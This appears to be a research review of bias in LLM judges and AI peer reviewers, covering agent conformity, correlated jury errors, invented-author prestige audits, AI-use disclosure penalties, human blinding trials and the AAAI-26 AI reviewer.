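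A second experiment changes how we should interpret this influence. Choi and colleagues took conversations between two ordinary agents and changed only the second agent's title, leaving every message the same. The table shows how often the first agent's verdict matched the second agent's initial one, again for the 80 comparisons:

| Model and second agent's title | At the start | After 12 messages |
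|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "General Public" | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o, "Expert" | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, "General Public" | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, "Expert" | 85.0% | 100% |

Titles do not seem to have made agents more persuasive. With DeepSeek R1, the expert ended up with almost the same amount of agreement as an ordinary partner, and with GPT-4o it ended up with much less. The title mainly made its holder less likely to agree with the first speaker. Choi and colleagues conclude that authority works in these debates because the titled agent holds its position while the ordinary agent is flexible.

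GPT-4o's figures are also low because it often scored the two texts equally when it had a title, and its partner did not follow these neutral verdicts. The tasks had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the final verdicts were better or worse because an expert held to its position.

In all three models that Batra and colleagues tested, a peer's stated track record swayed answers more than the peer's professional status did. Giving the track record more weight is sensible as long as the record is real.

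### Why extra judges add so little

A developer can avoid conformity by keeping the judges apart and then take a majority vote, but the judges may still make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries by asking one model the same question several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to fool judges, the errors in repeated votes had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

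The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is an odd example of a jury failing to help, because a judge that is usually wrong shouldn't benefit from voting, and five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Across all of these juries on LLMBar, accuracy estimates that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 points. Accounting for the correlation between votes reduced the typical error to 0.8 points.

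The correlation can be turned into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would carry the same amount of information:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/*ρ*.

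Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

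Some of the errors that the nine models shared may be reasonable minority readings. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed.

Better judges don't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, which has labels for the better answer:

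| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The mixed panel had far more effective votes but was slightly less accurate than those three. Effective votes measure how much the judges' errors overlap, not how good the judges are, and adding a weak judge for variety can make a panel less accurate overall.

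*SLMJury* (2026) found little benefit from voting among small models and none from debate. The best three-judge vote beat the best single judge by 0.06 points, while every debate scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest member.

Shared errors also make comparisons between AI systems look more certain than they are. If ten judges who share errors each vote on 100 pairs of answers, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues tested simulated comparisons twice, first counting every vote as a separate observation and then counting each pair as one. In one category of questions, 28% of the comparisons were statistically significant only when every vote counted separately, compared with at most 2% in mathematics.

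## Audits of AI peer review with invented authors

Auditors of AI peer review give a model the same paper under many invented author lines and compare the scores or decisions. Researchers test employers for discrimination in the same way, by sending out made-up job applications that differ only in the applicant's name or background and counting the replies. *Who Pays for Open Review* (2026) notes that the audits can separate the effect of reputation from that of quality because the manuscript stays the same.

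The method works better for testing models than for testing employers. An employer who received the same résumé forty times would notice, so researchers have to write many different résumés, which vary in quality. A language model has no memory of earlier requests when each one is separate, so it can review the same paper any number of times.

### Strong and weak institutions

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used 252 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, which had accepted half of them. They credited each paper to a single invented author at one of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua, or one of eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos, Henan University and Texas A&M University–Kingsville. Each institution had one male and one female author, so every paper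 had 16 versions from highly ranked institutions and 16 from lower-ranked ones, giving 256 comparisons per paper.

Nine models rated the papers from 1 to 10. The hard rating is the whole number that a model gives when it always picks its most likely next word. The soft rating is an average of all ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each:

soft rating = Σ *r* × *P*(*r*)

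For example, suppose a model assigns 60% probability to a rating of 6 and 40% to a rating of 5 when the author is at MIT, but 55% and 45% when the author is in Lagos. The hard rating is 6 both times, but the soft rating falls from 5.60 to 5.55. The audit counts this as a tie in hard ratings and a win for MIT in soft ratings.

These are the results for the accepted papers. The last two columns give the strong institutions' share of comparisons, excluding ties.

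| Model | Hard wins, strong / weak | Soft wins, strong / weak | Strong share, hard | Strong share, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% / 7.4% | not measured | 77% | – |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% | 49.8% / 29.6% | 70% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% / 6.2% | not measured | 71% | – |
| Mistral Small | 14.0% / 5.5% | 65.3% / 29.8% | 72% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6% / 9.5% | 52.8% / 44.5% | 59% | 54% |
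| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8% / 9.4% | 53.0% / 44.1% | 58% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% | 68.6% / 26.6% | 74% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% / 2.0% | 52.1% / 35.4% | 56% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% | 56.8% / 27.7% | 61% | 67% |

Every model favoured the strong institutions, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite looks the most biased by hard ratings. Ministral 8B looks almost neutral by the same measure because 94.2% of its comparisons were ties, but it favoured the strong institution in 68.6% of comparisons by soft ratings.

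Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret this gap as a hidden bias that training has masked, but the last two columns suggest a simpler explanation. Soft ratings go to two decimal places and seldom tie, so comparisons that tie on hard ratings become wins for strong institutions in some cases and weak ones in others. With Ministral, the win rate for weak institutions also rose, from 1.5% to 26.6%. Excluding ties, strong institutions won 74% of its comparisons by hard ratings and 72% by soft ones. In five of the seven models with both measures, the preference was slightly weaker in the soft ratings. The soft ratings therefore show that the preference extends to papers whose hard ratings tie, but not that the models are more biased than their hard ratings indicate.

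Some reviews mention the affiliation. Gemini wrote that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", and QwQ called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign". In a few cases, QwQ mentioned a weak affiliation and gave the paper a higher score than the same paper received with a strong one.

Half of the weak institutions are in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam or Zimbabwe, and the researchers matched the authors' names to the country. A comparison between Liam Smith at MIT and Tatenda Moyo at Midlands State University in Zimbabwe therefore mixes prestige with nationality. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) varies prestige and country independently, but its models scored candidates rather than papers. In a further experiment that varied both the institution and the journal, the journal's prestige had the larger effect.

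### When a soft difference matters

If a venue uses only the hard rating, a difference only in the soft rating doesn't harm the author. But a model at its default settings usually draws its rating at random from the probabilities behind the soft rating. In the example above, the author in Lagos would get a 5 instead of a 6 in five more of every hundred reviews. A venue that averages many reviews from one model gets a result close to the soft rating.

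A soft difference can matter even more if the venue ranks papers by it. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, measured this with 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. They changed each paper's required AI-use disclosure and kept the author line the same. One version of the disclosure reported no AI use, and another reported that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step.

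One of the reviewers was Jev, a decision model from the CALM rerun. Jev returns a probability for each of six rating levels, so each review gives both a most likely rating (the equivalent of hard) and an expected rating (the equivalent of soft). On a scale from 0 to 10, the agent statement lowered the most likely rating by 0.11 on average and the expected rating by 0.44.

Leysen and colleagues then simulated a venue that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, and let one accepted paper at a time disclose the AI agent. They subtracted the rejections that a second review would produce even without the disclosure. The disclosure caused the rejection of 13 in every 100 accepted papers when they used the most likely rating, and 77 in every 100 when they used the expected rating.

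Both figures come from the same reviews. The most likely rating has only six possible values and seldom changes. The expected rating took 111 different values, with many accepted papers just above the cutoff, so a small drop pushed most of them below it. The simulation is also an extreme case, because only one paper at a time lost points. If every paper lost the same amount, the ranking would not change.

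We can't do the same calculation for the institutions in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, because a win rate doesn't show how large the score differences are. Ministral's 68.6% win rate could come mostly from differences of 0.02 points, which would rarely matter, or of 0.4 points, which could decide many borderline papers.

### Papers near the cutoff

Macharla Vasu and colleagues did check how often an author line changed the decision for four of their models. They started with decisions made without any author information, then added a strong or weak affiliation:

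| Model | Accepted papers that became rejections, strong / weak | Rejected papers that became acceptances, strong / weak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 19.0% / 23.0% | 7.1% / 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 17.5% / 23.8% | 6.3% / 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% / 7.9% | 21.4% / 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% / 17.5% | 16.7% / 10.3% |

The strong affiliation did better in every case, by 2 to 7 percentage points. But adding an author also changed how lenient the models were. With the two DeepSeek models, adding even a strong affiliation turned more acceptances into rejections than rejections into acceptances. With QwQ, adding even a weak one did the opposite. A venue that switched one of these models from named to blind review would therefore change both how many papers pass and whose papers pass.

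The exact figures depend on the cutoff, which the researchers describe as the 31.7th percentile of each model's ratings. ICLR accepted 31.7% of submissions that year, so accepting the same share would put the cutoff near the 68th percentile.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, revised August 2026) used papers that were much further from rejection. The researchers took ten research articles published in the journal *PNAS* in early 2025 and reworded the titles and abstracts so that GPT-4o mini could no longer recognise the real authors. The model then acted as editor and as specialist reviewer. It judged every paper 50 times blind and 50 times for each combination of 40 invented names and four universities. It answered five separate questions about each version, for a total of 402,500 responses.

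The design paired two prestigious universities with less prestigious public ones nearby: Harvard with Bridgewater State, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. This avoids the problem with nationality, because all four are American and each pair is in the same state.

The effects of prestige were small. A low-prestige affiliation lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and remained significant in each after correction for multiple testing. A low-prestige affiliation also raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, but this was only just significant (*p* = 0.045), and no effect on rejection was significant within any single field.

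Showing the reviewer any author had a larger effect, reducing rejections by 1.7 percentage points, compared with an average rejection rate of 6.7%. Even a paper with an author from a low-prestige university was more than one percentage point less likely to be rejected than the same paper with no author. But this estimate relies on only 500 blind reviews, so 1.7 points amounts to eight or nine reviews.

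As editor, the model rejected almost the same share of blind submissions (10%) as named ones (9.97%). With ten papers, these rates suggest that it rejected one paper almost every time and the other nine almost never. If so, no decision was close enough for a name to change it. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for unpublished papers that are closer to rejection.

One effect on rejection survived correction. The reviewer's rejection rate for women, relative to men, was 1.6 percentage points higher at the low-prestige universities than at the high-prestige ones. Neither gender nor race had a significant effect on rejection by itself.

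### Bias or a reasonable guess?

Howell and colleagues call the prestige penalty a bias because the text was identical across affiliations, so the affiliation carried no information about the work. By the logic of statistical discrimination, though, the penalty is a mistake only if the model's estimates of the institutions are wrong or it gives those estimates too much weight.

Howell and colleagues provide some evidence that such beliefs are wrong. They had GPT-4.1 nano write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors. The model gave tenure far more often to authors at the prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions. It gave tenure to 54.6% of men, close to the national figure of 53.7% for full-time teaching staff, but to only 31.1% of women, well below the national 40.8%. This evidence is indirect, since a different model reviewed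 the papers and tenure is a poor measure of how good someone's papers are.

### Famous names, long records and weak CVs

Harvard on the author line is a fairly mild cue, because many people of varying ability work there. A famous name is much more specific. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis*, credited 330 economics papers to real, top-ranked economists, to made-up people and to six universities. With one blind version, each paper had 27 versions, for a total of 8,910. Four models rated each version from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is) for a leading journal. This table shows the change from the blind version, with the effect of journal rank in the last row for comparison:

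| Author line | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked male economist | +0.39 | +0.03 | +0.40 | +0.23 |
| Top-ranked female economist | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.35 | +0.18 |
| Made-up man | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Made-up woman | +0.10 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| MIT | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| University of Cape Town | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
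| Chulalongkorn University, Thailand | +0.03 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| *Journal ranked 76–100 instead of 1–25* | −0.47 | −0.61 | −0.58 | −0.27 |

For GPT-4o mini and Llama, a famous man's name raised a paper's score by more than four-fifths of the difference between papers from the top and bottom quarters of the ranked journals. Famous names did not affect Claude's scores, but it still scored papers from MIT slightly higher.

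Pataranutaporn and colleagues find that top female authors are penalized relative to top male authors. Made-up men had no advantage over made-up women, however, so the gap may come from how famous these particular economists are. They also describe the effect of made-up names as indistinguishable from zero, although their estimates for GPT-4o mini are statistically significant. Howell and colleagues' audit also found that this model judges a paper more favorably when it has any named author.

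Three of these audits tested GPT-4o mini, so we can compare cues with the model held constant. A Harvard or Stanford affiliation raised the score by about 1% compared with a less prestigious neighbouring university. An MIT affiliation raised it by 0.17 points compared with Cape Town, or roughly 5% of the model's typical rating for an economics paper, and a famous man's name raised it by about 11%.

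Macharla Vasu and colleagues found the same pattern. GPT-4o mini gave papers from strong institutions a higher hard rating in 15.3% of comparisons on accepted papers. When the researchers kept the author's name and affiliation but changed the publication record, the author with 100 papers at top venues beat the author with none in over 40% of comparisons. A senior principal investigator beat an undergraduate in roughly 25 to 45% of comparisons with GPT-4o mini and three other models, but in about 6 to 15% with smaller models such as Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B. The junior or unpublished author rarely won. These contrasts are extreme, and a real author line seldom includes a publication count, but a reviewing system that looks up author profiles could easily add one.

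Weak credentials may affect scores more than strong ones. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 500 abstracts on ten criteria, with and without a made-up CV. In a separate test, they added famous names to 1,000 abstracts. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them.

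Many abstracts already had top marks, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. This comparison may overstate the CV's effect. If adding any text to a prompt moves scores up and down a little, the lowest scores will tend to rise and the highest to fall, whatever the text is about. Testing a neutral page of similar length would have shown how much of the effect came from the CV. Sajeva and Merialdo also report averages over all abstracts, which don't have this problem.

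The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, changed its scores least. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they contain more information about authors and institutions. This could explain the effect of famous names, but recognizing an invented CV as weak requires no background knowledge. A small model may simply be less sensitive to the text it is given.

### Judges that barely react to anything

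Two audits found no bias towards prestigious affiliations. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, gave five open models 200 papers on organ transplantation and had them guess the quartile of each paper's journal within its field. The models saw every paper with no affiliation, with a prestigious one and with a less prestigious one. No model's guesses depended significantly on the affiliation, although Qwen 2.5 came close (*p* = 0.054). Qwen placed slightly more papers in the bottom quartile when they had the prestigious affiliation, so the difference was not a preference for prestige.

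The models were also poor at the task. They chose the right quartile 25 to 35% of the time, when random guessing would get 25%. Because most of their guesses fell into one or two quartiles, they couldn't show much bias or much judgement.

Shen and colleagues may also have missed an effect because of the affiliations they chose and the way they compared the results. The prestigious affiliation was the US National Institutes of Health, and the less prestigious one was the Walter Reed Army Institute, which is itself fairly well known in medicine. They compared the overall distribution of guesses under each affiliation, but counting how often the same paper changed quartile would have been a more sensitive test.

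Earlier evidence also points to a small effect. Shen and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Wedel and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 accepted or rejected 30 abstracts under 30 affiliations. The acceptance rate differed by 1.7 percentage points between higher and lower affiliations, compared with 12.5 points in earlier research on people.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, audited two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Qwen's average score was 7.43 for blind papers, 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with a low-prestige one. Pixtral's averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08.

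But the papers' quality hardly affected the scores either. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average score of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Given only the text, both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. Alharbi also inserted 145 errors into some of the papers, and the models found only 12.1% of them with an ordinary prompt. Adding author information made no difference to how many they found.

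In theory, a judge that is this bad at reading papers should rely more on the author's reputation. These models seem to have relied on neither the paper's content nor the author's reputation and given almost every paper a 7. The low-prestige institutions were also invented, so the models could not have learned anything about them. Alharbi's result is good evidence that these two models don't reward affiliations when they score papers this way, but it doesn't show that they review fairly.

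### Choosing between people

The task can also reverse a preference. In *Need or Reputation*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives requests for an article, a dataset or a CV. In a pilot, each model considered one request at a time and approved every request, whatever country it came from. The researchers then made the models choose between two people.

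Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small models tended to choose the other person, with Llama 3.1 8B picking the one from the Global South 30% of the time and Gemma 3n 15%. The large models mostly responded to national income. They strongly favoured people from poor countries, but had little or no preference for the Global South when both countries were equally rich.

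The effect of seniority also reversed. The AI reviewers in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' audit favoured senior researchers, but when four people of different rank asked for a free copy of an article, GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. These preferences don't contradict each other, because a PhD candidate probably needs a free copy more than a professor does, and that has nothing to do with who writes better papers.

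The pilot shows that auditors who score one paper at a time can miss a model's strong preference for some authors. The model may approve every paper, and the preference appears only when places are limited, as they always are at a conference that accepts a fixed share of papers.

### Newer reviewers

The invented-author audits of AI reviewers used models from 2025 or earlier. Leysen and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Like an author's identity, an AI-use statement describes who did the work without changing the work itself.

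Reporting that AI had polished the writing, written code or given feedback on the research didn't significantly change any newer model's average rating compared with no AI use. The agent statement lowered some ratings. When asked for a rating alone, Argon took off 0.48 points and Sonnet 0.19. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant penalty.

The average penalty again predicted decisions poorly. In the simulated venue, Argon's rejection rate for accepted papers rose by 16 percentage points and Sonnet's by 18, although Sonnet's average penalty was less than half as large. The damage also depends on whether the penalty is spread evenly or falls on a few papers.

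Some doubt about the experiments may be reasonable, since a reader has to trust whoever ran them. Leysen and colleagues reply that the reviewers lowered the rating without checking any code or data, and that a doubtful reviewer should examine the work more closely rather than lower its rating.

Asking the models to write a review before giving a rating reduced the penalties. Argon's fell from 0.48 to 0.32 points and Sonnet's from 0.19 to 0.13. The largest change was in the penalty for a statement that AI had done all the work, including the research ideas. Gemini 3.8 Flash deducted 4.12 points for this statement when it gave only a rating, but 0.51 when it wrote a review first.

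## Trials and records from real review systems

The audits used invented authors, but several journals and conferences have run trials with human reviewers and real authors. They hid the authors' names from some reviewers but not others, and in two cases followed the papers for years afterwards.

### What names do to human reviews

From 1987 to 1989, the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to single-blind or double-blind review. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, reports that referees were more critical when they didn't know the author, and that the journal accepted fewer papers. Uchida reproduces the acceptance rates for authors at ranked universities:

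| University's rank | Papers | Accepted, single-blind | Accepted, double-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 149 | 28.2% | 29.5% |
| 6–20 | 274 | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| 21–50 | 239 | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Below 50 | 426 | 7.1% | 6.2% |

Blinding mostly hurt authors just below the top and did not help those at the bottom. The gap between the top 20 universities and the rest narrowed only from 13.5 to 11.5 percentage points. The samples are also small. If half of the 274 papers in the second row went to each kind of review, the 7.5-point drop amounts to about ten papers.

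Each of those papers had only one kind of review. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared both kinds on the same papers at a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly split the programme committee in half, showed authors' names and affiliations to only one half, and gave each paper two reviewers from each half.

Reviewers who saw the names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper by a famous author as reviewers who didn't. The multiplier was 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a blind reviewer has a 50% chance of recommending a paper, these multipliers raise the chance to 62%, 61% and 68%. Tomkins and colleagues estimate that the names helped these papers as much as a quality improvement of 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations would have.

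Some of that effect may come from which reviewers got which papers. Reviewers first bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names bid for 22% fewer and favoured top institutions. A reviewer who bid for a paper because they admired the author's earlier work would probably have been generous anyway. *The role of author identities in peer review* also mentions published concerns about the trial's design and methods. The trial can't show how names affected acceptance, because the organisers ended it before the discussion stage so that no paper's chances would depend on its group.

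A much larger effect appeared in a trial with a single finance paper. It had two real authors at the same university, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith, with 54,000 citations, and an early-career researcher, Sabiou Inoua, with 42. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, had a journal editor send 3,299 invitations to review it. They varied which author's name appeared, if any, and kept the paper off the internet until they had the reviews. These were the recommendations from the 313 reviewers whose invitations named nobody:

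| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Smith | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on all six questions about its content, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Smith and Inoua both wrote the paper, so neither group of reviewers was given false information. But the two groups judged the same paper differently, so they can't both have been right.

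When the invitation included a name, 38.5% of the people who replied agreed to review for Smith, compared with 28.5% for Inoua. Those who agreed to review Inoua's paper were also milder than reviewers who learned the name only from the manuscript. This partly offset the name's disadvantage, and the remaining difference from fully anonymous review was not statistically significant. An audit that assigns papers to an AI judge has no stage at which reviewers can decline.

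These experiments need a comparison group because human reviewers disagree so much. In a study that Tomkins and colleagues describe, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, with invented authors at unknown institutions. Nine got a full review, and the journals rejected eight of those. Reviewers might also have rejected many of them under the original names, so the result doesn't prove prestige bias. A machine learning conference later put some of its submissions through two separate committees and found that a second committee would accept only 38 to 64% of the papers that the first had accepted.

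### Did knowing the author help?

Uchida randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to a neuroscience conference to two blind and two non-blind reviewers, who couldn't choose their papers. All of them read a short description and a two-page summary, never the full paper. The non-blind reviewers also saw the authors' names, though not their affiliations. These were the average scores from 1 to 10:

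| Applicant | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| Top 20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| Lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Hiding names helped students by lowering everyone else's scores. If the conference had used only the non-blind scores, students' papers would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than those of non-students from similar institutions. With only the blind scores, the gap would have been one point. At the conference's acceptance rate of about 60%, blinding barely changed the gap between institutions.

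Five years later, Uchida counted citations. Papers that ranked 10 percentile points higher among the blind scores ranked 2.6 points higher in citations on average, and the same was true of the non-blind scores. Blind scores predicted publication in high-impact journals slightly better (2.2 against 1.8), but the difference was not significant. So blinding changed who got in without measurably changing how well the reviews predicted success.

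Citations partly reflect fame, which should have helped the non-blind reviewers, but they still had no advantage.

However, the trial could have missed a small benefit from showing names. Uchida can generally rule out that blinding lowered citations by more than five per accepted paper, but can't rule out a smaller loss. Five citations is only a tenth of a standard deviation, but it is about a fifth of the average submission's 26 citations.

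*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports a similar result for 530 submissions to the annual conference of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. Each submission received both kinds of review, and the two predicted eventual publication and poster quality about equally well. Neither predicted the quality of accepted talks, their attendance or the number of questions the audience asked.

The two kinds of review agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions. Two panels under identical rules would also disagree about many papers, so names did not necessarily decide the other 60%. In Uchida's data, switching from non-blind to blind scores would have replaced 30% of the accepted papers. Differences between individual reviewers account for roughly 25 of those 30 percentage points, and changes in papers' expected scores account for only about 5.

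The direction of the bias also varies. Showing names to reviewers put students at a disadvantage at the neuroscience conference, but at the decision-making conference, reviewers who saw names favoured first authors who were PhD students and papers with senior co-authors. They also rated Asian first authors lower than white ones. An AI judge trained on one field's reviews could learn preferences that reviewers in another field don't share.

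Blinding may also affect the quality of reviews. In an older medical trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, reviews averaged 3.5 out of 5 for quality when the author's identity was hidden and 3.1 otherwise.

### Visible reputations at ICLR 2026

Public review records cover thousands of papers, compared with a few hundred in trials. *Who Pays for Open Review*, by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, uses the records of ICLR 2026, which had 18,789 submissions with ratings. The conference was officially double-blind but let authors post preprints under their own names. The researchers therefore called a paper "open" if a preprint had appeared before review began, and "blind" if none had appeared by the time of the decisions.

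They sorted authors' institutions into ten tiers, mostly by university ranking. Their estimates imply these rating differences between the bottom and top tiers on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10:

| Whose institution counts | Blind papers | Open papers | Extra difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.306 |
| Most prestigious author's | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.041 |
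| Average of all authors | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.008 |

Papers from prestigious institutions got higher ratings even when no preprint was available, perhaps because they were better papers. Visible names could explain only the additional gap among papers with preprints, which is at most 0.19 points.

An effect that small can still matter for papers near the cutoff. Among open papers, moving the most prestigious author up one tier raised the chance of an average rating of at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points. It raised the chance of reaching 2 by only 0.2 points and the chance of reaching 7 by only 0.3 points. The increase is larger at 4.5 partly because more papers have ratings near that value.

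The records can't separate the effect of a visible name from the effect of authors' reasons for posting preprints. Suppose well-known laboratories post only their best papers, while unknown authors post everything in the hope of being noticed. Ratings would then rise more steeply with reputation among the posted papers, even if no reviewer looked up a name. Authors who posted early did come from higher-ranked universities, with an average rank of 343 compared with 427 for the others.

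Zhao and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound, but it could also be too low. A preprint reveals the author only to reviewers who find it. If a third of reviewers found the preprints, and the papers were otherwise comparable, the effect on those reviewers would be three times the measured difference. A 2023 study of five earlier years of ICLR, which they cite, found that early posting had a small effect on acceptance that was similar for authors of high and low reputation, which would be unexpected if reputation had a strong effect.

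The researchers also had five AI models rate 600 of the same submissions with invented descriptions of the author. Four of the models, including Claude Opus 5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol, gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous researcher with over 100,000 citations instead of a "less established researcher". The average across all five is uncertain, because the paper gives it as both 0.32 and 0.18 for what appears to be the same setup. These figures don't show that AI reviewers are more biased than people, because the models read an explicit description of the author in every prompt, while many human reviewers may never have seen the preprint.

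### What the AAAI-26 reviewer could see

The AI reviewer at AAAI-26 is the best documented of those in actual use. AAAI told authors that the reviewer had access only to the anonymous PDF, which would exclude author profiles, human reviews and human scores. But Biswas and colleagues report that it used a web search tool to assess significance, so it could also read whatever its searches returned.

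| AI system | What it received | Web search | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 reviewer | anonymous PDF and a text conversion | yes, to assess significance | no |
| AAAI-26 quality checker | the finished AI review, without the paper | not described | no |
| AAAI-26 discussion summary | human reviews and discussion | not stated | yes |

Biswas and colleagues checked 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews and found only one real mistake, a paper credited to the wrong venue. This is good evidence that the model cited real work, but the team doesn't report how often a search returned a named preprint of the submission.

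The search took place in the stage where a name could most easily influence the review. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers and ran the system on them. In its final reviews, the system caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. Conference participants also complained most often that it judged novelty and impact poorly. A leaked name could therefore influence the assessment of significance more than the checking of a proof.

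AAAI had two safeguards against bias. Senior committee members were to flag biased statements, and a second AI model checked the reviews for revealed identities and for judgements that seemed to depend on gender, geography or similar factors. Both safeguards can only catch bias that is visible in the review, but AI judges often fail to mention the labels that influence them.

We can't tell from the pilot whether the AI reviews changed which papers were accepted, because every paper had one, leaving no comparison group. Among the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. The AI reviews contained no scores, so there are no ratings to compare between famous and unknown authors. Outsiders can't rerun the system with names added either, because AAAI keeps the exact prompts secret to make manipulation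 harder.

In the second phase, AAAI had a model summarise the discussion of each paper for senior committee members, who received the summary before the final decision. The model was therefore shown other people's verdicts by design. AAAI's FAQ doesn't state whether it also saw the numerical scores or knew which reviewers were senior. A summary that gave too much weight to the first or most confident reviewer could influence the decision even if the model gave no opinion on the paper.

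### Other systems in use

Two earlier conference systems had narrower tasks. NeurIPS 2024 offered authors an AI assistant for the submission checklist, and ICLR 2025 used AI to give reviewers feedback on their reviews. The ICLR system therefore had to read human reviews. *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026) also lists an AI-assisted reviewing experiment at NeurIPS 2026.

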